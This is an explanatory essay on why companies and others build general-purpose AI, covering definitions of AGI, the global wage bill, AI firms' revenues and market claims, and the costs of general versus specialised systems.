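# The incentives to build general-purpose artificial intelligence, and the pursuit of intelligence for its own sake

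## General-purpose AI and the kinds of reason for building it

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many unrelated kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not have in mind. ChatGPT, the best-known example, drafts letters, explains chemistry and writes computer programs. Large companies now build such systems at great expense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. People give several reasons for building these systems, and a person can accept any one of them without accepting the others. The systems can do paid work, armed forces expect an advantage from them, and companies and states fear that a rival will build them first. Some builders also want greater intelligence to exist regardless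 of how it is used.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

A narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

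The border between narrow and general AI is less clear than the chess example suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts self-driving cars as narrow. AlphaFold 3 only predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, counts it as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models like it to many other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that instead grades generality in five levels, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task people do.

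Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to match the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities taken from the psychology of human testing. They call this human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI, because one educated adult lacks the specialised know-how of a whole workforce. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and Genewein and colleagues picture a system more capable than large organisations of people.

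By late 2026, general-purpose AI systems had done work that very few people could do. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include AI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and its faster methods of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing relies. AI also rewrote a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The same systems can still fall short at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capability.

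Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick acknowledged that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. More test results would not necessarily settle whether a system is AGI, because the answer also depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it compared the claim with five families of definition and found support only under the one that counts performance on a chosen set of tasks.

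### Two definitions of general intelligence

Two definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) bear directly on why anyone would build it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, one would list the kinds of work that people pay for and ask whether machines do most of them better. Raising one's own children or caring for a sick parent takes a good deal of intelligence, but it counts only to the extent that someone puts a price on it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes the definition as tracking economic value, and repeats an earlier criticism that it treats other kinds of work as worth less.

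Aguilera Briones makes a good case for the charter's approach, arguing that AGI matters to society largely because of what it does to work, so a definition tied to work measures what people care about. But economic value is not a property of a mind. A machine that is cheap and runs all night can displace a worker without matching the worker's understanding, and a machine could match people at things for which no labour market exists. The wording also leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites leaked documents with an even more commercial definition, in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tied AGI to a profit of $100 billion.

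Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their definition, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, whether a person, a dog or a program. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and it sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

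One of their examples is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it keeps both coins if it guesses right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins have a bias, a capable agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this frame, and they combine performance across all of them into one score:

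$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ an environment. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which may never exceed 1. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect this cap. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor in front of *V* halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, which they regard as part of intelligence.

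The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score. It earns nearly full marks at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and everywhere else the machine fails. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that merely keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation. It is hard to imagine a buyer for the crude program. That does not matter to the score, because nothing in the sum stands for a price, a wage or a customer. (Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no procedure computes *K* in general. It works as a definition and can only be approximated as a test.)

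Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would object that no definition of AGI is free of values, and they have a point even here, since Legg and Hutter chose to count only success at goals and to favour simple environments. But those choices are not commercial. Anyone who sets out to build AGI in the charter's sense is aiming at something that competes with paid workers, whatever their further purpose. Someone could pursue intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense for years without thinking of a buyer, though they might still be working in a commercial setting. *From AGI to ASI* lists both Legg and Hutter among its authors, each with Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

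### Incentive, motive and stated justification

A definition of general-purpose AI describes what someone is trying to build, but not why. Imagine a firm that says it builds AI to cure disease but earns nearly all its money from software that drafts emails and reconciles invoices. Curing disease is the firm's justification, the reason it gives in public. The income from office software is an incentive, a feature of the firm's situation that makes building better AI profitable, whether or not anyone there is motivated by the money. The motive is what actually drives the people in charge. They may care about disease and see the office software as a way to fund the research, or they may want money, fame, or some of each.

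The firm's statements and accounts do not settle whether it is pursuing cures or profit. Better evidence comes from occasions when the two aims conflict, such as when the firm must choose between a model that would help biologists and one that would sell more office subscriptions. Even that choice is uncertain evidence, because a founder who cares only about cures might choose the subscriptions to stay in business. Surveys of AI projects' professed goals do not settle the question either, because they record the projects' justifications, which may differ from their motives.

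Motives are just as hard to identify in real cases. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the head of OpenAI, attributes "buying huge amounts of compute [computing power] while our revenue is relatively small" and other odd-looking decisions to a belief in universal prosperity. He may well be sincere, but a company that simply expected large profits later would make the same purchases today, so we cannot tell from the purchases which explanation is right.

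### Flammable tables

An incentive can also favour a property that nobody wants. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of tables. If people will pay well for tables, and the only wood available, or the cheapest, is flammable, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for one that resists fire.

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that make and carry out plans based on a broad understanding of the world, including what they could do with more power over it. He gives three reasons why builders might end up with such systems. The one he gives the most weight is that planning and understanding may be useful for the tasks people want done. The second is that, with the available techniques, the most efficient way to automate many tasks may be to train a system of this kind and then adapt it to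 each task. The third is that these abilities may emerge from training without anyone aiming for them. The tables illustrate the second and third reasons.

A shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries does not need a system that can also write poetry and prove theorems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's general-purpose system. If renting such a system is the cheapest way to get a good chatbot, the shop helps pay for general capabilities it does not need.

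The strength of this incentive depends on the available alternatives. A cheap fire-resistant wood would remove the incentive to make flammable tables, and a cheap narrow model that answered delivery questions equally well would remove the incentive to build the chatbot on a general one. Carlsmith says that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, at least at the levels of performance he had in view. He also thinks people have a poor record when they argue that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task.

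### Instrumental and final value

People who want general intelligence may want it in two ways. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. A bus ticket has only instrumental value. Many people think friendship has both, since friends are useful and would be worth having even if they were not.

Most of the case for general-purpose AI is instrumental. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner to acquire other abilities, and credits it with medicine, agriculture and industry. It also observes that intelligence makes possible some goods that many people value for themselves, such as scientific understanding, art and moral reflection. Even if these goods are ends in themselves, intelligence is still a means to them. A physicist who wants a superintelligence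 in order to learn what dark matter is, for example, wants it instrumentally. Someone who valued intelligence as an end would have to think the world better for containing it, even if nothing further came of it.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is little help with that idea. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Their measure ranks agents by how well they reach goals, which doesn't show whether a high rank is worth anything in itself.

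### Who decides

Building general-purpose AI depends on decisions by many people. Researchers choose which problems to work on and whom to work for, while company heads choose what to build and when to sell it. Investors matter a great deal because few researchers could pay to develop a leading system from scratch, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Customers supply the revenue. Governments buy systems and fund research, and they can restrict both.

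These groups can support the same training run for different reasons. A researcher may want to understand how minds work, while her employer wants to beat a competitor. The pension fund that holds the company's shares wants a return, and a defence ministry may want better intelligence analysis. The motives of one group are therefore weak evidence about those of another. A project can also continue after one of these reasons disappears. If the researcher lost interest in minds, the company could hire someone else, as long as it still had funding. Customers usually have the plainest reason, since they have work that needs doing and currently pay people to do it.

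## Machines as servants and the value of human work

People wanted work done without human workers long before computers existed. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who can think and speak, and tripods that roll to the gods' assembly by themselves. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle mentioned the tripods in his discussion of slavery in the *Politics*. He wrote that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre without a hand to guide them, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Aristotle was explaining why households kept slaves, whom he classed as living tools, and he did not expect such machines to exist. But his remark contains a commercial argument for them, since a tool that works by itself saves its owner the cost of people to do the work.

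The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and is based on *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour. The play's robots are living creatures made of synthetic flesh, and a company sells them around the world as cheap workers. Domin, the general manager, expects them to make goods so plentiful that nobody will be poor or have to work. When the robots revolt, he insists that he never cared about the shareholders' dividends and only wanted to free people from drudgery. The firm's business manager says instead that the company made so many robots because everyone wanted to buy them.

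### The wage bill

Pay is the largest cost in the world economy. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* update (2024) puts labour's share of world income at 52.4%, including what self-employed people earn from their own work. World output is about $120 trillion a year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*). At that share, people earn roughly $63 trillion a year from work.

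Call this sum *W*. Suppose machines take over a share *s* of the work, measured by the wages it used to earn, and their sellers charge a fraction *p* of those wages. The sellers' revenue *R* and the buyers' saving *B* are then

$$R = s\,p\,W \qquad\qquad B = s\,(1-p)\,W$$

If *s* is 10% and *p* is 20%, sellers take in $1.26 trillion a year and buyers save $5.04 trillion. For a single bookkeeper on $40,000, the employer would pay $8,000 for the machine and save $32,000. These values are illustrative, but they show why a seller would want a general system. The seller of a program that only keeps books can never earn more from it than bookkeepers' wages, however good it becomes. If the program can also draft contracts and answer customers' questions, the seller can compete for the wages of lawyers and call-centre workers too.

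Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who argues against building AGI, writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that companies want AGI in particular mainly because it could replace workers one for one. He thinks less general AI can already make workers more productive. He also thinks a worker won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, while a company will pay that much to replace the worker. He is probably right about workers buying their own tools, but employers buy tools as well. A tool that made a $200,000 programmer a tenth more productive would be worth about $20,000 a year to the firm, even if nobody lost a job.

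The wage bill only counts work that somebody pays for now. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), also tried to value what most people cannot yet afford. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts from the premise that "everything civilization has to offer is the product of our intelligence". If machines could supply that intelligence cheaply, he reasons, they could give everyone on Earth a standard of living that people in a rich country would find respectable, without inventing anything new. This would take a roughly tenfold rise in world output, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion in his figures. Russell treats the extra $674 trillion as a yearly income and converts it into a single sum today with a discount rate of 5%, meaning that a dollar next year is worth about 5% less than a dollar now:

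$$\frac{\$674\ \text{trillion}}{0.05} \approx \$13{,}500\ \text{trillion}$$

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The division assumes that the whole gain starts at once and lasts for ever. A discount rate of 10% would halve the result, and a 20-year wait at 5% would cut it to about $5,100 trillion. Russell's premise also requires that land, energy and materials don't run short first, since building houses takes more than intelligence. The sum is the value to everyone on Earth, and no company could collect most of it, so it is better evidence for why someone might want human-level AI to exist than for why a firm would pay to build it.

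### What companies tell investors

Aguirre wrote that most companies and investors avoid saying publicly that AGI would replace workers. But in August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market", the yearly revenue it would collect if it won every possible customer, exceeded $30 trillion. According to Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, the figure is so large because it counts the human labour that AI models could do, whereas software firms normally count spending on software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of only $2.4 trillion in the previous year.

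The $30 trillion figure is hard to reconcile with the wage bill. Machines that charged a fifth of the human wage would bring in only $12.6 trillion, even if they did every job on Earth. To reach $30 trillion, they would have to do nearly half of all paid work at full human wages, or all of it at about half those wages. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, expects professional investors to treat the figure as a kind of mission statement. He thinks they will look harder at nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported ambition to reach almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. Those sales would equal about 0.3% of the wage bill.

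SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, published its own market estimate of $28.5 trillion in a prospectus in May 2026, with AI accounting for $26.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). The largest part was $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications". Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, traced that figure to a measure of the global digital economy, so it is not an estimate of office wages. The firm also found that SpaceX had not said which year the total was for. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that its market estimates "may prove to be inaccurate".

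OpenAI's pitch to investors is not yet public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported that the company, then valued at $852 billion, had filed its prospectus confidentially. In *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI to list its shares in 2027.

### Spending, revenue and losses

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Fortune, October 2026). The total of up to about $740 billion includes some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026).

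The companies that sell the leading models earn far less than this. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, December 2026).

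Anthropic has grown faster. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the charge arose because Anthropic's stock had risen and it had to revalue notes that were due to convert into shares. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the half-year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion.

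These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of paid work, measured by wages, that machines now do. In the third quarter OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $26.8 billion, or about $107 billion at a yearly rate. If all of that came from replacing paid work at a fifth of its wage, the two companies' systems would be doing about 0.85% of the world's paid work. The real share is probably lower, because many customers use the systems to help with work they still do themselves, or for things nobody was ever paid to do.

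The spending is hard to justify unless that share rises a great deal. If sellers reached the $1.26 trillion of the earlier example and kept a fifth of it after running costs, they would need about three years to earn back what four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Anthropic has also committed to buying computing power years in advance. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports $637 billion of such commitments, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Many of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, but its own contracts include minimum payments whether or not it needs the capacity. Some of the commitments are not firm, however. Either side can cancel a deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

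Half the companies in the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, Fried reports, but those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin took this as a sign of room to grow, saying "We are so early." It could also mean that large companies have found little more worth paying for. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that after firms invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

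Commercial hopes for AI have exceeded its abilities before. Russell recalls that in the mid-1980s companies saw commercial potential in expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, and that the bubble then burst. Companies selling AI today have much more revenue, but people invest because of what they expect to earn, and those expectations can be wrong.

### The contract that tied AGI to profit

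Microsoft invested early in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide when OpenAI had built it. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed on a contractual definition the year before, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate $100 billion in profit. That was roughly the maximum total profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors.

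This is an absurd definition of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a contract term, because lawyers can argue about a profit forecast more easily than about whether a machine understands chemistry. The test also protected Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and could hardly cut Microsoft off by announcing AGI. The clause is therefore only weak evidence that anyone at either company thinks of AGI as a way to make $100 billion.

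Microsoft and OpenAI have since replaced these terms. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 they changed the deal again, so that OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far its technology has progressed. Much less money now depends on whether a system counts as AGI.

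### Robots in factories and homes

Aristotle's weavers worked with their hands, as do many of the people whose wages make up *W*. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof-of-concept trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. A factory manager could not decide whether to buy the robot from that figure alone. At that rate, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would get about 20 wrong, and whether it was cheaper than a person would depend on who had to catch the mistakes and how long they took to fix.

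General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had several models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Because the robot was simulated, this result is further from useful work than the one at Mercedes-Benz. But it suggests that a company might not need to build a separate model for every kind of machine, which would lower the cost of adding physical work to *s*.

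Homes are harder for robots than factories because the objects, the rooms and the people in them keep changing. Errors also add up over a long chore. If clearing a table takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about two times in three. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it could not do alone, so buyers would still be paying partly for human work.

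A capable household robot would also compete with unpaid work. *Care Work and Care Jobs* (International Labour Organization, 2018) estimated that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework every day, worth about 9% of world output at the minimum wage. Most families would save no wages by giving this work to a robot. They would have to pay for the robot out of their income, as they do for a washing machine, so what they could afford would limit its price.

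### How much work AI can save

The best-known low estimate of what AI will add to the economy comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, asked how much AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years in the United States. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each of them. From earlier studies he took the following numbers:

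- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their place in the economy.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost of such a task, the average from two experiments on customer support and professional writing. As labour makes up only part of the cost of a task, the total saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments used tasks that were easy to learn and had clear measures of success, and he expected later tasks to be harder.

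With Acemoglu's figures of 4.6% for *s* and 27% for the saving, the wage-bill formula implies that buyers worldwide would save about $780 billion a year by the end of the decade, though his data are American. This is not much more than four companies planned to spend on capital in 2026. Sellers would gain even less, because AI in the experiments helped people work faster, so most of the remaining 73% of the labour cost would still go to the worker and only a little to the software's seller.

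Economists who use Acemoglu's method can get much larger results. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replaced his inputs with other published estimates and found gains between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. At their median of 0.68, AI would add as much in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. The method is simple, so nearly all of the disagreement is about its inputs.

Those numbers quickly became outdated. The two experiments tested tools from the early 2020s, which helped with a reply or a short document, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. A saving of 27% poorly describes what AI can now do in programming. Acemoglu also left out most of what AI might do for science, because he doubted that new discoveries would affect output much within ten years. AI's results in mathematics make large effects on research more plausible, though a proof about fluid flow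 does not by itself raise output.

Acemoglu's caution is better supported on how fast firms will benefit. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* reports two arguments from people in the industry who have no obvious reason to play AI down. James Manyika of Google explained why it is much easier to automate a task than a job, and Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human labour will resist automation. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee also supports this caution. A firm that automates nine of an accountant's ten tasks may still need an accountant, in which case it saves some of her time but not her salary. The wage-bill argument is therefore strongest for systems that can do all ten tasks.

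### Who keeps the gains

The fraction *p* depends on competition. If one company had the only machine that could do a job, it could charge just under the human wage. If ten companies had equally good machines, each would undercut the others until the price was close to the cost of running the machines. Buyers would then keep nearly all of the saving.

The economic historian Brad DeLong expects something like this. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, he argues that nobody will make a super-fortune by selling the use of language models, because nothing stops a rival from offering a near-equivalent one. He calls this the "airline scenario". Airlines are useful to almost everyone who flies, but competition has often left them with thin profits. Some evidence supports him. Fried reports that Anthropic told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers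 who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model an immense number of times to train another. If they are right, Anthropic was earning money from people who were copying its product.

DeLong admits that he once made the same argument about Google and Facebook and was very wrong. An undated forum post, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, gives one reason he might be wrong again. Software often has "superstar economics", in which the best product earns far more than one that is only slightly worse. The best search engine, according to the post, is 100 times as profitable as the second best. A small lead in quality might matter as much for AI, especially in work where mistakes are expensive. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third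 quarter, which is well above an airline's usual profit margin but well below Google's, so it does not show whether DeLong is right.

Cloud companies may profit whichever model wins. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried. The same three companies sell Anthropic computing power and own shares in it. They would still collect fees and rent if competition pushed the price of AI work close to its cost. A price war would hurt the companies that build the models but give buyers more reason to use them, since a lower *p* means a larger saving on every wage.

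### When wages fall

Wages are also most people's income. In the example with *s* at 10%, workers would lose $6.3 trillion a year unless they found other jobs, and the money would go to employers and the sellers of the machines. If employers had to compete for customers, they would pass the saving on through lower prices, and people could buy more with whatever they earned. Domin counts on this in *R.U.R.* when he promises that goods will cost next to nothing. If employers kept the saving as profit, it would go to shareholders, who are richer on average and tend to spend a smaller share of what they receive. Shops that sell ordinary goods might then lose customers.

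The wage bill would not stay at $63 trillion. People who lost their jobs would look for others and push pay down there, and sellers of machine work would have to charge less than the lower wages people would then accept. A seller that charged a fifth of the wage would therefore earn less from the same work. This is another reason to doubt market estimates that multiply today's wages by the share of work that machines could do.

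Even so, the prospect of weaker demand gives any one company little reason to avoid replacing its workers. A supermarket chain that replaces its clerks with machines keeps the whole saving on their pay. The clerks then spend less, but most of that loss falls on their landlords, garages and other shops, and only a little on the chain. Each employer can therefore gain by replacing workers, even if employers as a group lose customers as a result.

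## Why buyers want general machines that act on their own

Using one system for thousands of tasks can save money on building systems, and letting a system act without asking first saves the time of the people who would otherwise supervise it. Lower wage bills alone don't explain why buyers would want either generality or autonomy, because a machine with neither can save wages too. Pocket calculators only do arithmetic, and only when someone presses the keys, yet they took over sums that offices once paid clerks to do. A buyer might want one quality without the other. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but leaves every action to its user.

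### One system for many tasks

Suppose a company can automate each of *n* tasks with a special system that costs *F* to build. Alternatively, it can build one general system for *G* and then pay *a* to adapt it to each task. The general system is cheaper when

$$G + na < nF, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n > \frac{G}{F-a}$$

If *F* is $1 million, *a* is $100,000 and *G* is $900 million, the threshold is 1,000 tasks. For 200 tasks, special systems would cost $200 million and the general one $920 million. For 3,000 tasks, special systems would cost $3 billion and the general one $1.2 billion.

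Hardly any company has 1,000 tasks worth automating at these prices, but a company that sells AI to other companies could easily find that many among its customers. The US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations contains 18,796 tasks (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, 2026), and the general system would pay for itself after automating about 5% of them. This is one reason a few sellers build general systems and other firms rent them.

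The formula understates the advantage in one respect, because it assumes that all *n* tasks are worth automating even if each needs its own system. Automating the translation of a regional hospital's discharge notes might save $300,000 over the life of the system. Building a system just for that task would lose money if it cost $1 million, but adapting a general one for $100,000 would save money. Much of the world's work probably consists of tasks like this, too small or too unusual to justify their own systems.

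The formula also leaves out running costs, which favour special systems. A large general model usually costs more per use than a small narrow one. If the difference is one cent, a buyer who saved $900,000 by not building a special system will have lost that saving after 90 million uses. A company that filters billions of emails for spam therefore has good reason to build a small filter, even if a general model could do the same job.

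### Which vision tasks are worth automating

The best evidence on these costs comes from computer vision, in which software recognises things in images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the cost of vision systems with the pay of the people who now do the tasks. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that software could technically do 80% of these tasks, but only 23% of the total, measured by pay, were also cheap enough to automate. Acemoglu used the same 23% in his forecast. According to a 2024 brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, vision tasks account for less than 2% of US pay outside farming, and those worth automating account for about 0.4%.

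The brief gives the example of a small bakery whose bakers check whether ingredients have spoiled. A camera and an AI model could do this. But if each baker spends only a few minutes a day on it, the bakery would save very little, and a system for five bakers might cost nearly as much to set up as one for fifty. Brookings attributes much of the gap between 80% and 23% to such "last mile" costs, the expense of fitting AI to a particular business.

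A general system does not automatically remove these costs. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, based their estimates on fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further for one task. The cost they measured was closer to *a* than to *F*, and it was still too high for most purposes. If each firm had to pay for its own system, only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks went to tasks worth automating.

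That share rose sharply when one provider could sell the same system to every firm with the same task. Such a system can be narrow. A company could make only a detector for spoiled flour, as long as it sold it to bakeries all over the country. Generality matters more for tasks that few firms share, because a seller can recover its costs only by serving many different tasks.

These results probably understate what is worth automating now. Li and colleagues relied on a survey from late 2023, and they expect the share to be considerably larger for AI in general than for vision alone. Language models can often take on a new task from written instructions without further training, so for a text-only task, *a* may be little more than a few hours of someone's time.

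### General against specialised systems

A low price doesn't make a general system worth buying if its work is much worse than a specialised system's. In automated planning, general models have caught up with specialised programs. A planning program looks for steps that lead from a starting situation to a goal, such as a set of truck routes that delivers every parcel. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared leading language models with Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planner that had won its track of an international competition in 2023. The best general models did better on a challenging set of problems, and some of their valid plans ran to several hundred steps. The test counted any plan that worked, so it doesn't show that the models would find the shortest or cheapest plan, which would matter to a haulage firm.

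The evidence from medicine is mixed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had asked at work. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the doctors didn't know which system had written each one. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 points on the quality of its sources. On accuracy, Claude and Gemini each won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points below its loss rate.

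This result has several limitations. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed finished. Every system did well on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time. On questions from another source, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points. Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study, with 12 doctors from one institution and questions from ChatGPT users, in which general systems did better on several measures. So each kind of system did best on questions from its own users. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

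Even if OpenEvidence is better, it may not be a rival to general-purpose AI for the purposes of the cost argument. Feng and colleagues class it as a large language model, the same broad type of system as the other three, and credit its lead to engineering and customisation for doctors. If a company can get such a lead by adapting a general model, it is paying *a*, and its success adds to the demand for general models.

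Restricting a general model to one domain can also improve its work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten language models in single-domain settings and as general agents that had to handle several domains. Most did 10% to 30% worse on average as general agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance fell by more than 60% on reasoning tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by only 7% overall. The large differences between these 2025 models suggest that generality does not cause a fixed loss in performance. For a buyer with one kind of task, though, the loss was a reason to want a general model in a specialised product.

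### Many services instead of one machine

Buyers may never need a single machine that does everything. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2019 that advanced AI could develop as a collection of separate services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a part. One of these services would be developing new ones. If that made special systems much cheaper to build, the cost argument for generality would weaken. If *F* fell from $1 million to $200,000, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 1,000 tasks to 9,000.

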